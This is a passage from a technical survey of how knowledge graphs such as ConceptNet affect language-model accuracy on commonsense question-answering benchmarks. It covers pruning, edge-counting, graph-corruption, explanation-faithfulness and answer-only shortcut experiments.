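Results on OpenBookQA, whose test set has 500 questions, are mixed. QA-GNN raised RoBERTa's score from 64.8% to 67.8%, a gain of 15 questions, which is within the margin of error. Li and colleagues reached 74.9%, a gain of about 50 questions, which is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the best evidence in these comparisons that ConceptNet's facts can help on questions that people wrote without it. The gain depended on good retrieval. Accuracy fell to 70.9% when Li and colleagues removed the program that re-ranks the search results.

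Adding a graph can also lower accuracy. Yasunaga and colleagues repeated the OpenBookQA experiment with AristoRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa that also reads relevant science text. It scored 78.4% without a graph. Two older graph components lowered the score to 74.6% and 71.8%, while QA-GNN raised it to 82.8%. All three components used the same ConceptNet data, so the differences between them come from their design.

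### Larger models without a graph

On CommonsenseQA's official test of 1,140 hidden questions, QA-GNN raised RoBERTa's score from 72.1% to 76.1%. This four-point gain is close to the gain on the in-house split, so the improvement did not depend on that particular set of questions.

The best system on the leaderboard at the time used no graph. UnifiedQA, a language model trained on many question-answering datasets, scored 79.1%, answering about 34 more questions correctly than QA-GNN. Yasunaga and colleagues point out that UnifiedQA had more training data and 11 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as QA-GNN, which still came within three points of it. A graph was therefore a useful way to raise the score for anyone without the computing power to run a much larger model. The leaderboard was weaker evidence that a graph adds something a language model cannot learn from text, because more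 parameters and more training text produced a larger gain.

Among newer models, switching to a better language model also raised accuracy more than adding a graph did. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports in-house test scores for two OpenAI models without any training on the questions. GPT-3.5 scored 71.0% with no graph and 73.9% when the prompt included the relevant subgraph, a gain of 2.9 points. GPT-4 scored 78.6% with no graph, which is 7.6 points more than GPT-3.5 without one and higher than every RoBERTa system in the table.

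Choosing facts more carefully can help more. The same work introduces KnowGPT, which trains one program to search the graph for short, relevant chains of facts and another to choose the best way to present them for each question. Across three datasets, GPT-3.5 with KnowGPT beat GPT-3.5 alone by 23.7% on average and GPT-4 alone by 2.9%. It scored 92.6% on the OpenBookQA leaderboard, about the same as people.

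### Irrelevant facts in the prompt

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that irrelevant graph facts sometimes help, which should not happen if graph facts help because of their content. The researchers gave Llama 2-Chat, Meta's language model, the 1,221 development questions of CommonsenseQA and placed sentences from ConceptNet in the prompt. Some sentences came from a search for text similar to the question. Others came from a random walk, in which a program starts at one concept and follows edges to others, so that each fact leads to the next.

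The model scored 56.8% without extra sentences. Adding three unrelated facts that formed a connected path raised the score to 57.6%, and Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the connected structure itself improves reasoning. The evidence is weak because the gain is only nine questions, which is within the margin of error of about 2.8 points for a score at this level. Of the nine settings of this kind, two beat the baseline and seven scored below it.

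Unconnected irrelevant facts lowered accuracy to between 53.2% and 54.0%. A connected but irrelevant path therefore did less harm than unconnected facts, which is the clearer result. The best setting combined one relevant fact with a path from the question's main concept and reached 59.8%, a gain of 36 questions. That gain only just exceeds the margin and comes from the best of many settings, so it probably overstates the true benefit.

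Two details suggest the form of the prompt mattered as much as its content. The model scored 58.6% when Kim and colleagues put the most relevant fact before the question and 54.6% when they put it after. That difference is larger than the gain from any facts in the study. They also marked a response wrong if it named several options or added irrelevant statements, so extra sentences in the prompt could change the score by changing how the model phrased its reply.

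*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), a much larger study of factual questions, describes 30,841 trials in which six models received prompts containing facts from a knowledge graph. When about half of the facts were irrelevant, the score changed by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the facts also made almost no difference. But when the prompt contained entirely the wrong facts, under strict instructions, the score fell from 0.579 to 0.005, about the same as with no facts.

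In that study, supplying the right facts raised the score by 0.81 on questions that need a single fact. The gain shrank to 0.15, which was not statistically significant, when the answer lay four steps away in the graph. On CommonsenseQA the gains are a few points, probably because a language model already holds most of the everyday facts that ConceptNet could supply.

The same work retracts an early result as unfair because the trials without graph facts used looser instructions, and replaces it with one in which the instructions match. Differences in wording could also distort any comparison in which only one prompt contains a graph.

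### Scores near the ceiling

By late 2025, the best reported scores on CommonsenseQA had reached the human benchmark. *KGFR* (2025) describes a small graph neural network that searches a knowledge graph and passes facts to a large language model. The language model judges whether the facts are sufficient and can request more, up to three times. The designers trained the search component on questions about a different graph and did not retrain it for ConceptNet.

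With Alibaba's language model Qwen-max, the system scored 88.6% on the in-house test, compared with 88.9% for the human majority vote. The 0.3-point gap is about four questions, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The 88.6% is for the combined system, so it does not measure how much the graph contributed.

At this level of accuracy, CommonsenseQA is of little use for measuring the value of a graph. Qwen-max with the graph got about 140 questions wrong, and the answer key is probably wrong on some of those. A further gain would have to exceed roughly two percentage points, or about 22 questions, to be distinguishable from chance. Language models have improved since then, so current ones are probably close to the highest score the answer key allows, with or without a graph.

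To measure what a graph adds, researchers have therefore turned to facts that a language model is less likely to know. *ARK-V1* (Klein and Ohnemus, 2025) used CoLoTa, a set of questions that combine common sense with facts about obscure people, places and things. It tested a system in which a language model explores a knowledge graph step by step before answering. This system had substantially higher conditional accuracy than language models that reasoned in writing without the graph. Conditional accuracy counts only the questions that a system answers, so a system can raise it by declining the hard ones. With the graph, larger language models gave more answers and more correct ones, so the result still depended heavily on the model.

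## Experiments that simplify or scramble the knowledge graph

The best graph components raised RoBERTa's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by about five points. If ConceptNet's facts produced that gain, it should disappear when a component discards most of their content or when the graph is full of false facts. Researchers tested both predictions between 2020 and 2022. A component that only adds up edges was as accurate as the elaborate ones. False facts removed the gain on CommonsenseQA but hardly affected the gain on OpenBookQA.

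### What pruning removed

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, used pruning to find which parts the accuracy of KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN depends on. Pruning deletes parameters from a neural network, usually to make it smaller. In this version, each parameter is a bell curve of possible values instead of a single number. Training rewards correct answers but also favours wide curves, so a parameter keeps a narrow curve only if the answers depend on it. The method sets the other parameters to zero. The share of parameters left in a layer indicates how much the model needs that layer.

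Pruning removed almost everything in the layers of KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN that process the initial node embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each concept. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA still rose from 69.0% to 70.5% for KagNet, from 71.1% to 72.7% for MHGRN, and from 73.4% to 73.6% for QA-GNN. The models could therefore do just as well without information about which concept each node represented.

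QA-GNN's relevance scores also turned out to be unnecessary. When Yasunaga and colleagues removed them, the model answered only 11 fewer questions correctly, a difference small enough to be chance. Apart from the final scoring layer, the edge encoder was the hardest part to prune. It turns the relation on an edge and the types of the nodes at its two ends into numbers.

Because pruning happens during training, the rest of the network can adapt to the loss of a layer. The result therefore shows that the models do not need node embeddings to reach their usual accuracy, but not that the original, unpruned models ignored them.

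### A component that only counts

Wang and colleagues then built a graph component, the Graph Soft Counter, from what was left. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the relation and the types of the two nodes. A node can be a concept from the question, a concept from the answer option, some other concept, or the context node, which QA-GNN introduced to represent the question and option together. A small network learns the numbers during training. An AtLocation edge from "desk" to "schoolroom" gets the same number as one from "whale" to "ocean" if, in both cases, the first concept comes from the question and the second from the option.

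The counter then does two rounds of addition. Our example uses the question "Where does a child likely sit at a desk?" and the option "schoolroom". To keep the sums short, it assumes that "desk" is the only question concept in the graph. The values in this table are invented.

| Edge | Value |
|---|---|
| desk → context node | 0.5 |
| schoolroom → context node | 0.5 |
| context node → desk | 0.1 |
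| context node → schoolroom | 0.1 |
| desk → schoolroom (AtLocation) | 0.2 |
| schoolroom → desk (AtLocation, reversed) | 0.3 |

Every node starts at zero. In the first round, each node adds up the values of the edges that point to it, so "desk" gets 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 and "schoolroom" gets 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. In the second round, each edge first adds the value of the node it starts from to its own value. The edge from "desk" to the context node rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the edge from "schoolroom" rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The context node adds these to get 1.7, the graph score for "schoolroom".

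If the graph has no edge between "desk" and another option, "patio", each of the two concepts gets only 0.1 in the first round, and the context node ends with 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The model adds this graph score to the language model's score for the option. If RoBERTa gave "patio" 2.3 and "schoolroom" 2.0, the totals would be 3.5 and 3.7, and the graph would have changed the answer from "patio" to the correct one, "schoolroom".

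The score of 1.7 is also the sum of the six values in the table. This is true of any graph in which every concept has an edge to the context node, because the two rounds then add each edge exactly once. The whole procedure reduces to a weighted count:

graph score = Σₜ nₜwₜ

Here nₜ is the number of edges of type t, and wₜ is the learned value for that type.

The counter scored highest, at 74.5%, when the graph held only the concepts mentioned in the question and the option. Adding other concepts from ConceptNet, up to a limit of 32, 64, 128 or 256 nodes, lowered the score to between 72.8% and 74.4%. Concepts in the middle of a path, such as "classroom" on the way from "child" to "schoolroom", therefore did not help the counter. KagNet and MHGRN were designed to use such paths.

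### The counter's scores

| System | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Parameters in the graph component |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large alone | 68.7% | 64.8% | – |
| with MHGRN | 71.1% | 66.9% | 547,000 |
| with QA-GNN | 73.4% | 67.8% | 2,845,000 |
| with Graph Soft Counter | 74.5% | 70.3% | 3,000 |

The counter scored 1.1 points higher than QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA, a lead of 13 questions, which is too small to rank the two. On the official hidden test it led by one question, 76.2% to 76.1%. The near-tie is important because the counter has about a thousandth of QA-GNN's parameters. It also trained in about two hours, while the other components often took more than ten.

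In an even simpler version, Wang and colleagues counted how often each type of edge occurs in an option's graph and gave the raw counts to a small two-layer network. This reached 73.6% with one-step counts and 74.1% with two-step counts. Counting edge types was enough to reproduce all of QA-GNN's gain over RoBERTa.

On OpenBookQA's 500 questions, the counter answered 28 more correctly than RoBERTa alone and 13 more than QA-GNN. With AristoRoBERTa it raised accuracy from 78.4% to 86.7%, a gain of 41 questions that is unlikely to be chance. People wrote the OpenBookQA questions without ConceptNet, so this gain cannot come from overlap between the questions and the graph.

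Scores in these experiments are noisy, and how a model is selected can affect them as much as its design. Wang and colleagues found that QA-GNN's original OpenBookQA result, 70.5%, came from picking the version of the model that scored best on the test set. Picking by the development set, as is standard, gave an average of 67.8% over three training runs, which scored 70.2%, 64.8% and 68.4%. The 2.7-point correction is about as large as the counter's lead.

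Each run of the Graph Soft Counter scores about 74.5% on CommonsenseQA, but even two runs with the same design and graph were both right on only 69% of the questions. On roughly one question in nine, one run was right and the other wrong.

### How much knowledge a weighted count carries

A defender of graph components could reply that a weighted count still uses knowledge from the graph. An edge joins "desk" and "schoolroom" because somebody recorded that fact, and a model that prefers well-connected options uses many such records. The weights also differ by relation, and pruning left much of QA-GNN's edge encoder in place. On this view, Wang and colleagues showed that the older components were wasteful, but did not show that the graph was useless.

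The reply is right that the counter uses information from ConceptNet, and the OpenBookQA gain supports this. But because the edge values lie between 0 and 1, no edge can count against an option. ConceptNet has a relation, NotDesires, for things people do not want. A person asked what someone wants would treat such a fact as a reason to reject the option, but in the Graph Soft Counter it can only raise the option's score or leave it nearly unchanged. The counter also cannot combine two facts to reach a third, since it only adds.

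Wang and colleagues list the 30 highest learned values. Twenty of them, including the top nine, belong to edges between two question concepts, and the highest is 0.96 for Desires (reversed). The question's concepts are essentially the same for all five options, so these edges add the same amount to every score and cannot affect which option scores highest. Only edges that involve the option can do that, and their highest values are lower, at 0.31 for an "is" relation, 0.24 for HasProperty and 0.22 for Desires.

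The list of 30 includes no AtLocation edge between a question concept and an answer concept, and its lowest value is 0.04. If the list comes from the CommonsenseQA version of the counter, this absence is surprising, because nearly half of that test's questions came from AtLocation triples. It would also mean that the counter did not use a missing AtLocation edge to identify the option a worker had made up, which is one way the test's origin in ConceptNet could have helped it.

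This leaves a measure of how closely an option is related to the question, with some kinds of relation counting more than others. Liu, Cohn and Frermann had earlier found that accuracy improved when they merged ConceptNet's 17 relation types into one, which suggests that even the kinds of relation matter little. Relatedness is useful for answering questions, and people's sense of it is part of their everyday knowledge, but it is much less than the chains of inference that graph neural networks were supposed to perform.

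### Corrupting the graph of a trained model

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020), Raman, Agarwal and colleagues trained a graph-augmented model with the true ConceptNet, froze its parameters, then corrupted the graph in four simple ways and measured accuracy again. If the model uses facts as a person would, its accuracy should fall when the facts become nonsense.

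| Corruption | What it does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation swapping | Exchanges the relations of two random edges | (desk, AtLocation, schoolroom) becomes (desk, CapableOf, schoolroom) |
| Relation replacement | Gives an edge the relation that fits it worst | (desk, AtLocation, schoolroom) becomes (desk, Desires, schoolroom) |
| Edge rewiring | Connects an edge to a different concept | (desk, AtLocation, schoolroom) becomes (desk, AtLocation, ocean) |
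| Edge deletion | Removes edges until ten are left | (desk, AtLocation, schoolroom) disappears |

They also trained a program, called a policy, to corrupt the graph without lowering the model's accuracy. At each step the policy starts from a random concept, chooses one of its edges, and gives that edge a new relation from among those that fit worst. It learns by trial and error which changes earn the highest reward, and the reward is higher when the model's predictions are closer to the true answers. The aim is a graph G′ that differs as much as possible from the original graph G while the model still performs well:

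G* = the G′ that maximises f(G, G′) + g(G′)

Here f measures the difference in meaning between the graphs, and g is the model's performance with the corrupted one.

Raman and colleagues measured how much a corruption changed the graph. They trained a separate model to estimate how likely any triple is to be true in ConceptNet, then averaged its estimates over all the triples in a graph to get the aggregated triple score. This score is 0.94 for the original graph and should fall as the triples become less plausible. Two other measures compare the corrupted graph's structure with the original's. One uses the number of edges at each node, and the other uses clustering, meaning how often a node's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Both equal 1 for an unchanged graph.

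The triple score averages only over the triples that remain, so it doesn't reflect how many were deleted. After edge deletion, a graph with ten true facts scores 0.93, almost the same as the complete ConceptNet, while the clustering measure falls to 0.13. The clustering measure also falls to 0.14 after relation swapping, which leaves every connection in place, so it evidently depends on the labels as well as the connections.

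### Different results on the two tests

Raman and colleagues tested MHGRN and Relation Network, a simpler component that encodes each path between the question and the option separately.

| Graph at test time | Triple score | CommonsenseQA, Relation Network | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, Relation Network | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | – | 53.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
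| Original | 0.94 | 56.9% | 57.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped | 0.83 | 53.4% | 53.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Relations replaced | 0.33 | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Edges rewired | 0.51 | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 0.93 | 52.2% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by the learned policy | 0.32 | 55.2% | 55.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |

(The triple scores are for CommonsenseQA. Those for OpenBookQA follow the same pattern.)

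On CommonsenseQA, all four simple corruptions brought accuracy back to the no-graph level or slightly below it. Even swapping relations, which left the same pairs of concepts connected, was enough. The trained models therefore depended on ConceptNet's relation labels, and on this test their gain from the graph vanished when its facts became false, as it should. Accuracy fell gradually as more edges were corrupted. MHGRN lost its whole advantage once 60% of the edges had their relations replaced, but only at 100% when relations were swapped.

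The learned policy kept about half of the gain from the knowledge graph, although the graph it produced was as implausible as any of the others. The model scored 55% with this graph, about 1.7 points (21 questions) below its score with the original graph and about two points above its score with no graph. With 1,241 questions, either difference could be due to chance. Raman and colleagues found that the learned policy had a statistically significant advantage over ordinary relation replacement, but their test used three training runs, so it measured only the variation between runs.

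On OpenBookQA, no corruption of the graph lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, or five questions. Even with only ten edges left, the models scored 66.8% and 67.6%, compared with 62.0% for the language model alone. So the facts in the graph at test time did not produce the gain of 24 to 30 questions over the language model.

As a control, Raman and colleagues replaced the graph component's output with zeros, so the model received no information from the graph. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was then 53.1% and 54.0%, about the same as with no graph. On OpenBookQA it was 64.8% and 66.4%, which preserves more than half of the gain. Most of the OpenBookQA improvement must therefore have come from something other than the graph's information, such as the effect on the language model of training alongside a graph component, or luck in a test of only 500 questions.

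The two datasets thus support different conclusions about how these models use a graph. The CommonsenseQA models had learned to use ConceptNet's labels and lost accuracy when the labels changed. People wrote that test's questions from ConceptNet triples, which makes the labels easier to learn to use, and this ability may not carry over to other questions. The OpenBookQA models had learned to use the graph very little, so corrupting it did little harm. Their result is evidence that adding a graph can raise a model's score even if the model makes little use of it.

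Another reason a corrupted graph can sometimes match or beat the original, Raman and colleagues suggest, is that ConceptNet contains mislabelled edges that a relation change may happen to correct. That may explain an occasional small gain, but it cannot explain why the score on OpenBookQA held up when nearly all the edges were gone.

They repeated the experiment on systems that recommend music and films from a graph of facts about the items. They measured AUC, the probability that a system ranks an item the user chose above one the user did not, for which guessing gives 50%. For one system, KGCN, AUC on the music data stayed at 56.0% when they swapped the relations or rewired the edges to the wrong concepts. Deleting the edges reduced it to 51.0%, close to the 50.8% KGCN scored without a graph. KGCN's score depended on the graph having edges, but not on those edges being correct, so how a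 model uses a graph depends on the task as well as on the graph.

### The answer key in the learned corruption

The policy's results warrant more caution than those of the simple corruptions because its reward uses the true answers. For the recommendation experiments, Raman and colleagues computed the reward on development data, separate from the test set. For question answering, they do not say which data they used, and their formal objective defines performance as the score on the test set.

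How to interpret the 55% on CommonsenseQA depends on which questions the reward came from. If it came from the test questions, the policy could have chosen labels that pushed the frozen model towards the right options. The corrupted graph would then contain information about the correct answers, and a high score would show little about how the model normally uses facts. If the reward came from other questions, the policy found false labels that also work on new questions, which would be good evidence that the model responds to patterns in the labels that have no meaning for people.

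The simple corruptions don't use the answers, so they avoid the problem. On OpenBookQA they are enough to support the main conclusion, since they did almost as well as the learned policy. On CommonsenseQA the learned policy is the only evidence that a model can perform well with a nonsensical graph.

### When the graph helps

A graph can help on some questions and hurt on others, which an average score can hide. In *SALKG*, Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to identify the cases where the graph helps. They trained one model with a graph and one without, then measured the graph's usefulness for each answer option. For the right option, usefulness is the option's probability with the graph minus its probability without it, and for a wrong option the sign is reversed. For example, if the graph raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.6, its usefulness is 0.1.

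Chan and colleagues first measured how much accuracy would improve with a perfect choice between the model that used the graph and the one that didn't. They used the answer key to decide which model's score to count for each option. With RoBERTa and MHGRN, this raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 81.4%, compared with 73.3% when the graph was always used and 70.6% when it was never used. On OpenBookQA, accuracy reached 79.4%, compared with 69.8% and 68.4%.

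These figures don't prove that the graph is valuable for particular questions, because two models that use the same graph would produce similar ones. Two runs of the Graph Soft Counter with the same graph each scored about 74.5%, and both were right on 69% of the questions. At least one run was therefore right on about 80%, which is what someone with the answer key could score by choosing between them. Much of the 81.4% probably reflects ordinary variation between trained models.

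Chan and colleagues ran a fairer test by training a model to predict, without being given the answers, when to use the graph. With RoBERTa and MHGRN, it averaged 73.6% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 73.1% for the model that always used the graph, a gain of six questions. With Relation Network, a version that also learned which parts of the graph to attend to raised accuracy from 71.4% to 74.1%, or 34 questions. The same version trained on random labels scored 70.1%, so the information about the graph's usefulness did help in that case.

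Forcing a model to use the graph can substantially lower its accuracy. On OpenBookQA, a version that always used the graph and learned to focus on the parts marked as useful scored 51.5% with a component that reads generated paths, compared with 68.7% for RoBERTa with no graph. Chan and colleagues attribute such losses to questions for which the graph contains nothing useful, because training still pushes the model to focus on particular facts.

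### Whether people can use the paths

Besides raising accuracy, a knowledge graph might also help explain a model's answers. The graph component gives some paths more weight than others, and researchers often present the path with the most weight as the reason for the answer. For the question about the desk, that might be the path from "child" to "classroom" to "schoolroom". An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, because a sensible path may have had no influence on the model's choice.

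Raman and colleagues tested whether MHGRN's paths through the knowledge graph were plausible. For each test, they sampled 30 questions that the model had answered correctly and took the path it weighted most heavily for each answer option. Three people rated, from 0 to 1, how much sense each path made and how relevant it was to the question and option.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA, readable | CommonsenseQA, useful | OpenBookQA, readable | OpenBookQA, useful |
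|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Corrupted by the learned policy | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

One question asks what type of cards James chose over printed ones because he wanted to be more personal. The original path links "print" to "handwritten" through the relation Antonym, and the raters found this path sensible and useful. The corrupted path links them through NotDesires, and the raters gave it zero for both. Such clear cases were rare. The raters found most paths useless, even those from the original graph.

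The low usefulness ratings partly follow from the design. The raters saw a path for every option, and on CommonsenseQA four options in five are wrong, so the best available path to most of them would naturally seem irrelevant. The raters also disagreed a great deal. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, compares the observed agreement P with the agreement Pₑ that chance would produce:

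κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

The raters' agreement score was 0.19, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. That is too low to support conclusions from small differences, such as the slightly higher usefulness ratings for corrupted paths on CommonsenseQA. The ratings still show that people would struggle to learn why MHGRN chose an answer by reading the paths it weighted most.

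### Why graph-based explanations are incomplete

Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, argue that the paths would be unfaithful explanations even if people liked them. MHGRN and QA-GNN feed the language model's output directly into the final scoring step, so the language model can determine the answer by itself. An explanation drawn only from the graph omits the language model's contribution.

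They tested this by pairing each question with a different question's graph. If accuracy depends mostly on the graph component, it should fall to the level of guessing, which is 20% on CommonsenseQA and 25% on OpenBookQA. Unlike Raman and colleagues, they retrained the model for every condition, ten times each, so it could learn to ignore a useless graph.

They also tried to make the models rely more on the graph component, first by removing the language model's direct route to the final score, and then by also freezing the language model so that it could not learn the task. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs.

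| Model | CommonsenseQA, own graph | CommonsenseQA, another question's graph | OpenBookQA, own graph | OpenBookQA, another question's graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, unchanged | 70.3% | 69.7% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| QA-GNN, no direct route | 64.7% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| QA-GNN, no direct route and frozen | 30.5% | 19.5% | 40.7% | 25.3% |
| MHGRN, unchanged | 69.7% | 69.1% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
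| MHGRN, no direct route | 24.7% | 19.6% | 42.6% | 32.0% |
| MHGRN, no direct route and frozen | 24.5% | 19.8% | 41.0% | 36.0% |

In the unchanged models, using the wrong graph made no significant difference. QA-GNN did slightly better with the wrong graph on OpenBookQA. On CommonsenseQA, the right graph raised its score by 0.5 points, or about seven questions. Even with the wrong graph, both models scored a little above the 68.7% that earlier papers report for RoBERTa alone, which supports the suspicion that part of the published gain came from differences in training. Over ten runs, QA-GNN averaged three points below its published 73.4%.

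This seems to conflict with the CommonsenseQA result from Raman and colleagues, where corrupting the graph lowered scores by three or four points. The difference in method can explain much of the conflict. A frozen model that has learned to rely on ConceptNet's labels will make errors when they change, while a retrained model can learn to rely on the text instead. The loss after corruption measures how far a trained model depends on its graph. The comparison after retraining comes closer to measuring what the graph adds to the language model, which was very little for these models.

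The graph does hold some information about the answers. With the direct route removed and the language model frozen, QA-GNN scored 11 points above the shuffled condition on CommonsenseQA and 15 points above it on OpenBookQA. These scores are far below those of RoBERTa alone, so the language model already seems to get right most of what the graph component can work out.

MHGRN's 24.7% on CommonsenseQA is harder to interpret. Aglionby and Teufel call it close to chance because they take 25% as the chance level for both tests, but CommonsenseQA has five options, so chance is 20%. A guesser who ruled out the one option with no link to the question concept in ConceptNet would score about the same as MHGRN. That may be a coincidence, but even if it isn't, ruling out that option is a modest achievement for a component meant to reason over paths.

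The two designs differ in how faithful their explanations can become. In MHGRN, the text only helps to weight each path, so removing the direct route was enough to bring the shuffled score on CommonsenseQA down to chance. In QA-GNN, the text is a node in the graph and passes messages to the other nodes, so the language model's conclusions can still reach the answer through the graph. Its shuffled score stayed at 60.7% until Aglionby and Teufel also froze the language model. They expect explanations from GreaseLM, which mixes text and graph more closely, to be less faithful.

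Aglionby and Teufel acknowledge that their test is indirect, and some of its results are unstable. MHGRN's shuffled scores on OpenBookQA varied by more than ten points between runs once they had removed the direct route. The test also covers only models with a separate graph component, not systems that write triples into a language model's input as sentences. The changes that made explanations more faithful also removed most of the accuracy. Aglionby and Teufel argue that faithful explanations can be worth some loss of accuracy because developers can use them to find errors, but they leave open how to obtain such explanations while keeping accuracy reasonable.

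## Experiments on whether the questions can be answered by shortcuts

RoBERTa scores 68.7% on CommonsenseQA without a graph, which is most of the accuracy that graph-augmented models reach. That score is evidence of common sense only if the model needs the question to find the answer and has not seen the answer before. Researchers have found that models can pick out many of the answers from the options alone on HellaSwag, PIQA and CODAH, three commonsense tests that were not built from knowledge graphs. On CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, which were built from them, the options alone barely help. There is evidence of two other shortcuts on CommonsenseQA, which are exploiting the habits of a few prolific question writers and, for graph-augmented models, counting edges.

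### Scoring the options without the question

Researchers measure the answer-only baseline in two ways. Some use a model that has not been trained on the benchmark and pick the option it rates most probable as text. This shows whether right answers read more naturally than wrong ones. Others fine-tune the model on the options with the question left blank, so it can also learn patterns in the dataset, such as right answers tending to be longer.

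The following formula compares a baseline above chance with the model's score when it sees the question:

share = (answer-only score − chance) / (full score − chance)

The model could have made this share of its gain over guessing without the question, though it may still have used the question on some of those items. An options-only baseline near chance rules out giveaways in the options, but not shortcuts that depend on the question and an option together, such as a question word and an option word that often occur near each other.

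### Gopher on four commonsense tests

Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, measured this for Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, without training it on the tests. Besides HellaSwag and SocialIQA, they used PIQA, which asks for the better of two ways to do a household task, and WinoGrande, which asks which of two things a word refers to, as in "The trophy did not fit the suitcase because it is too big". The last column applies the formula above to their scores.

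| Test | Source | Guessing | Options only | With the question | Share available from options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | video captions, how-to articles | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 59% |
| PIQA | how-to website | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 76% |
| WinoGrande | written by crowd workers | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 4% |
| SocialIQA | ATOMIC | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 18% |

Gopher scores 80.5% on PIQA, but it still scores 73.2% when it sees only the answer options and not the question. On SocialIQA, the only one of the four tests that comes from a knowledge graph, its score from the options alone is about three points above chance. That is about 58 of 1,954 questions, slightly more than luck would explain, so the options probably do give away some answers, but not many. The small effect fits the way workers built the test, because many of its wrong answers are right answers to a different question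 about the same situation.

Larger models were also better at exploiting the answer options on PIQA. From the smallest model Hoffmann and colleagues tried, with 44 million parameters, to Gopher, accuracy rose by 17.9 points with the question and by 13.0 points without it, so most of the apparent progress did not depend on the question. On SocialIQA, accuracy without the question stayed between 35.5% and 36.9% at every size, while accuracy with it rose from 42.0% to 50.2%.

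Hoffmann and colleagues also put triples from a knowledge base into Gopher's prompt and saw no improvement. Earlier work had found that this helped weaker models, and they attribute the difference to Gopher's greater strength. Extrapolating from six model sizes, they estimated that reaching human accuracy on WinoGrande, SocialIQA and PIQA would take more than 100 trillion parameters, about 400 times Gopher's size. Scores have since risen much sooner than this estimate suggests. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, against 94% for people, according to figures collected in *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025).

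### How the scoring method changes the result

A language model without training on a test does not pick an option by itself. Researchers have to turn its word probabilities into a score, and there are several reasonable ways to do so. They can add up the log-probabilities of the option's words, which favours short options, or average them, which favours long ones. They can also use pointwise mutual information, which compares the option's probability after the question with its probability alone:

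PMI = log [ p(option | question) / p(option) ]

An option that is likely whatever the question gets no credit under this rule, so it removes the advantage that the answer-only baseline measures.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested a model with about 7 billion parameters while varying the scoring rule, the wording of the prompt and the part of the text they scored. Depending on the settings, accuracy ranged from 50.8% to 70.5% on HellaSwag and from 62.5% to 78.7% on PIQA, but it varied by only 4.6 points on SocialIQA and 2.3 on WinoGrande. The 19.7-point range on HellaSwag is about as large as the gain from including the question, which raised the model's accuracy from 50.4% to 69.5%. They changed only one kind of setting at a time, so the true range could be larger.

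The tests most sensitive to the choice of scoring rule are also the ones whose answer options hint at the correct answer. This may be partly because some rules give credit for using these hints and others cancel them out. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend that researchers either report the gap between a model's score and the answer-only baseline or score with mutual information. Without one of these, a zero-shot score is hard to interpret, and a difference between scores from two papers may reflect the scoring rules instead of the models.

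### Absurd options in CODAH

In *CODAH*, Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent giveaways by rewarding question writers for avoiding them. The writers, mostly computer science students, wrote the opening of a scene and four continuations, only one of them sensible. They immediately saw how a BERT model answered and earned extra credit if it was wrong. They earned more if it was still wrong after training on other students' questions, so a writer with an obvious habit would lose that second reward.

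Models could still answer many of the resulting 2,801 questions from the answer options alone. With the openings left blank in both training and testing, BERT scored 52.2% and GPT-1 scored 53.4%, where guessing gives 25%. With the openings restored, BERT scored 67.5% and GPT-1 scored 62.3%, so the answer options alone accounted for 64% of BERT's improvement over guessing and 76% of GPT-1's.

Chen and colleagues reply that rejecting an absurd option is itself common sense. For example, one wrong continuation has a man pick up his phone to tell his mother that he does not have his phone, which is clearly absurd even without the opening. They concede that the baseline's performance could also come from superficial patterns, such as the length of the right answer.

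The reply is partly fair, because noticing that contradiction takes everyday knowledge. But we can't tell from the 52% figure how much of the baseline's performance came from noticing absurdity and how much from length or style. Asking people to choose with the openings hidden would give a rough idea, since they would spot absurd continuations without having learned the dataset's quirks. Even if absurdity explained all of the baseline's performance, about half of the questions would be testing whether a sentence is sensible rather than whether it follows from the situation described.

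This defence doesn't apply to CommonsenseQA and isn't needed there, because the options are mostly bare concepts such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", none of which is absurd by itself.

### The options in CommonsenseQA

In *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*, Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether a model can answer CommonsenseQA from the options alone. RoBERTa-large, with no training on the benchmark, scored 22.0%, where guessing gives 20%. The difference is 12 of 611 questions, well within the margin of error. With only the options, the same model scored 60.6% on SWAG and 50.8% on its successor, HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25% on both.

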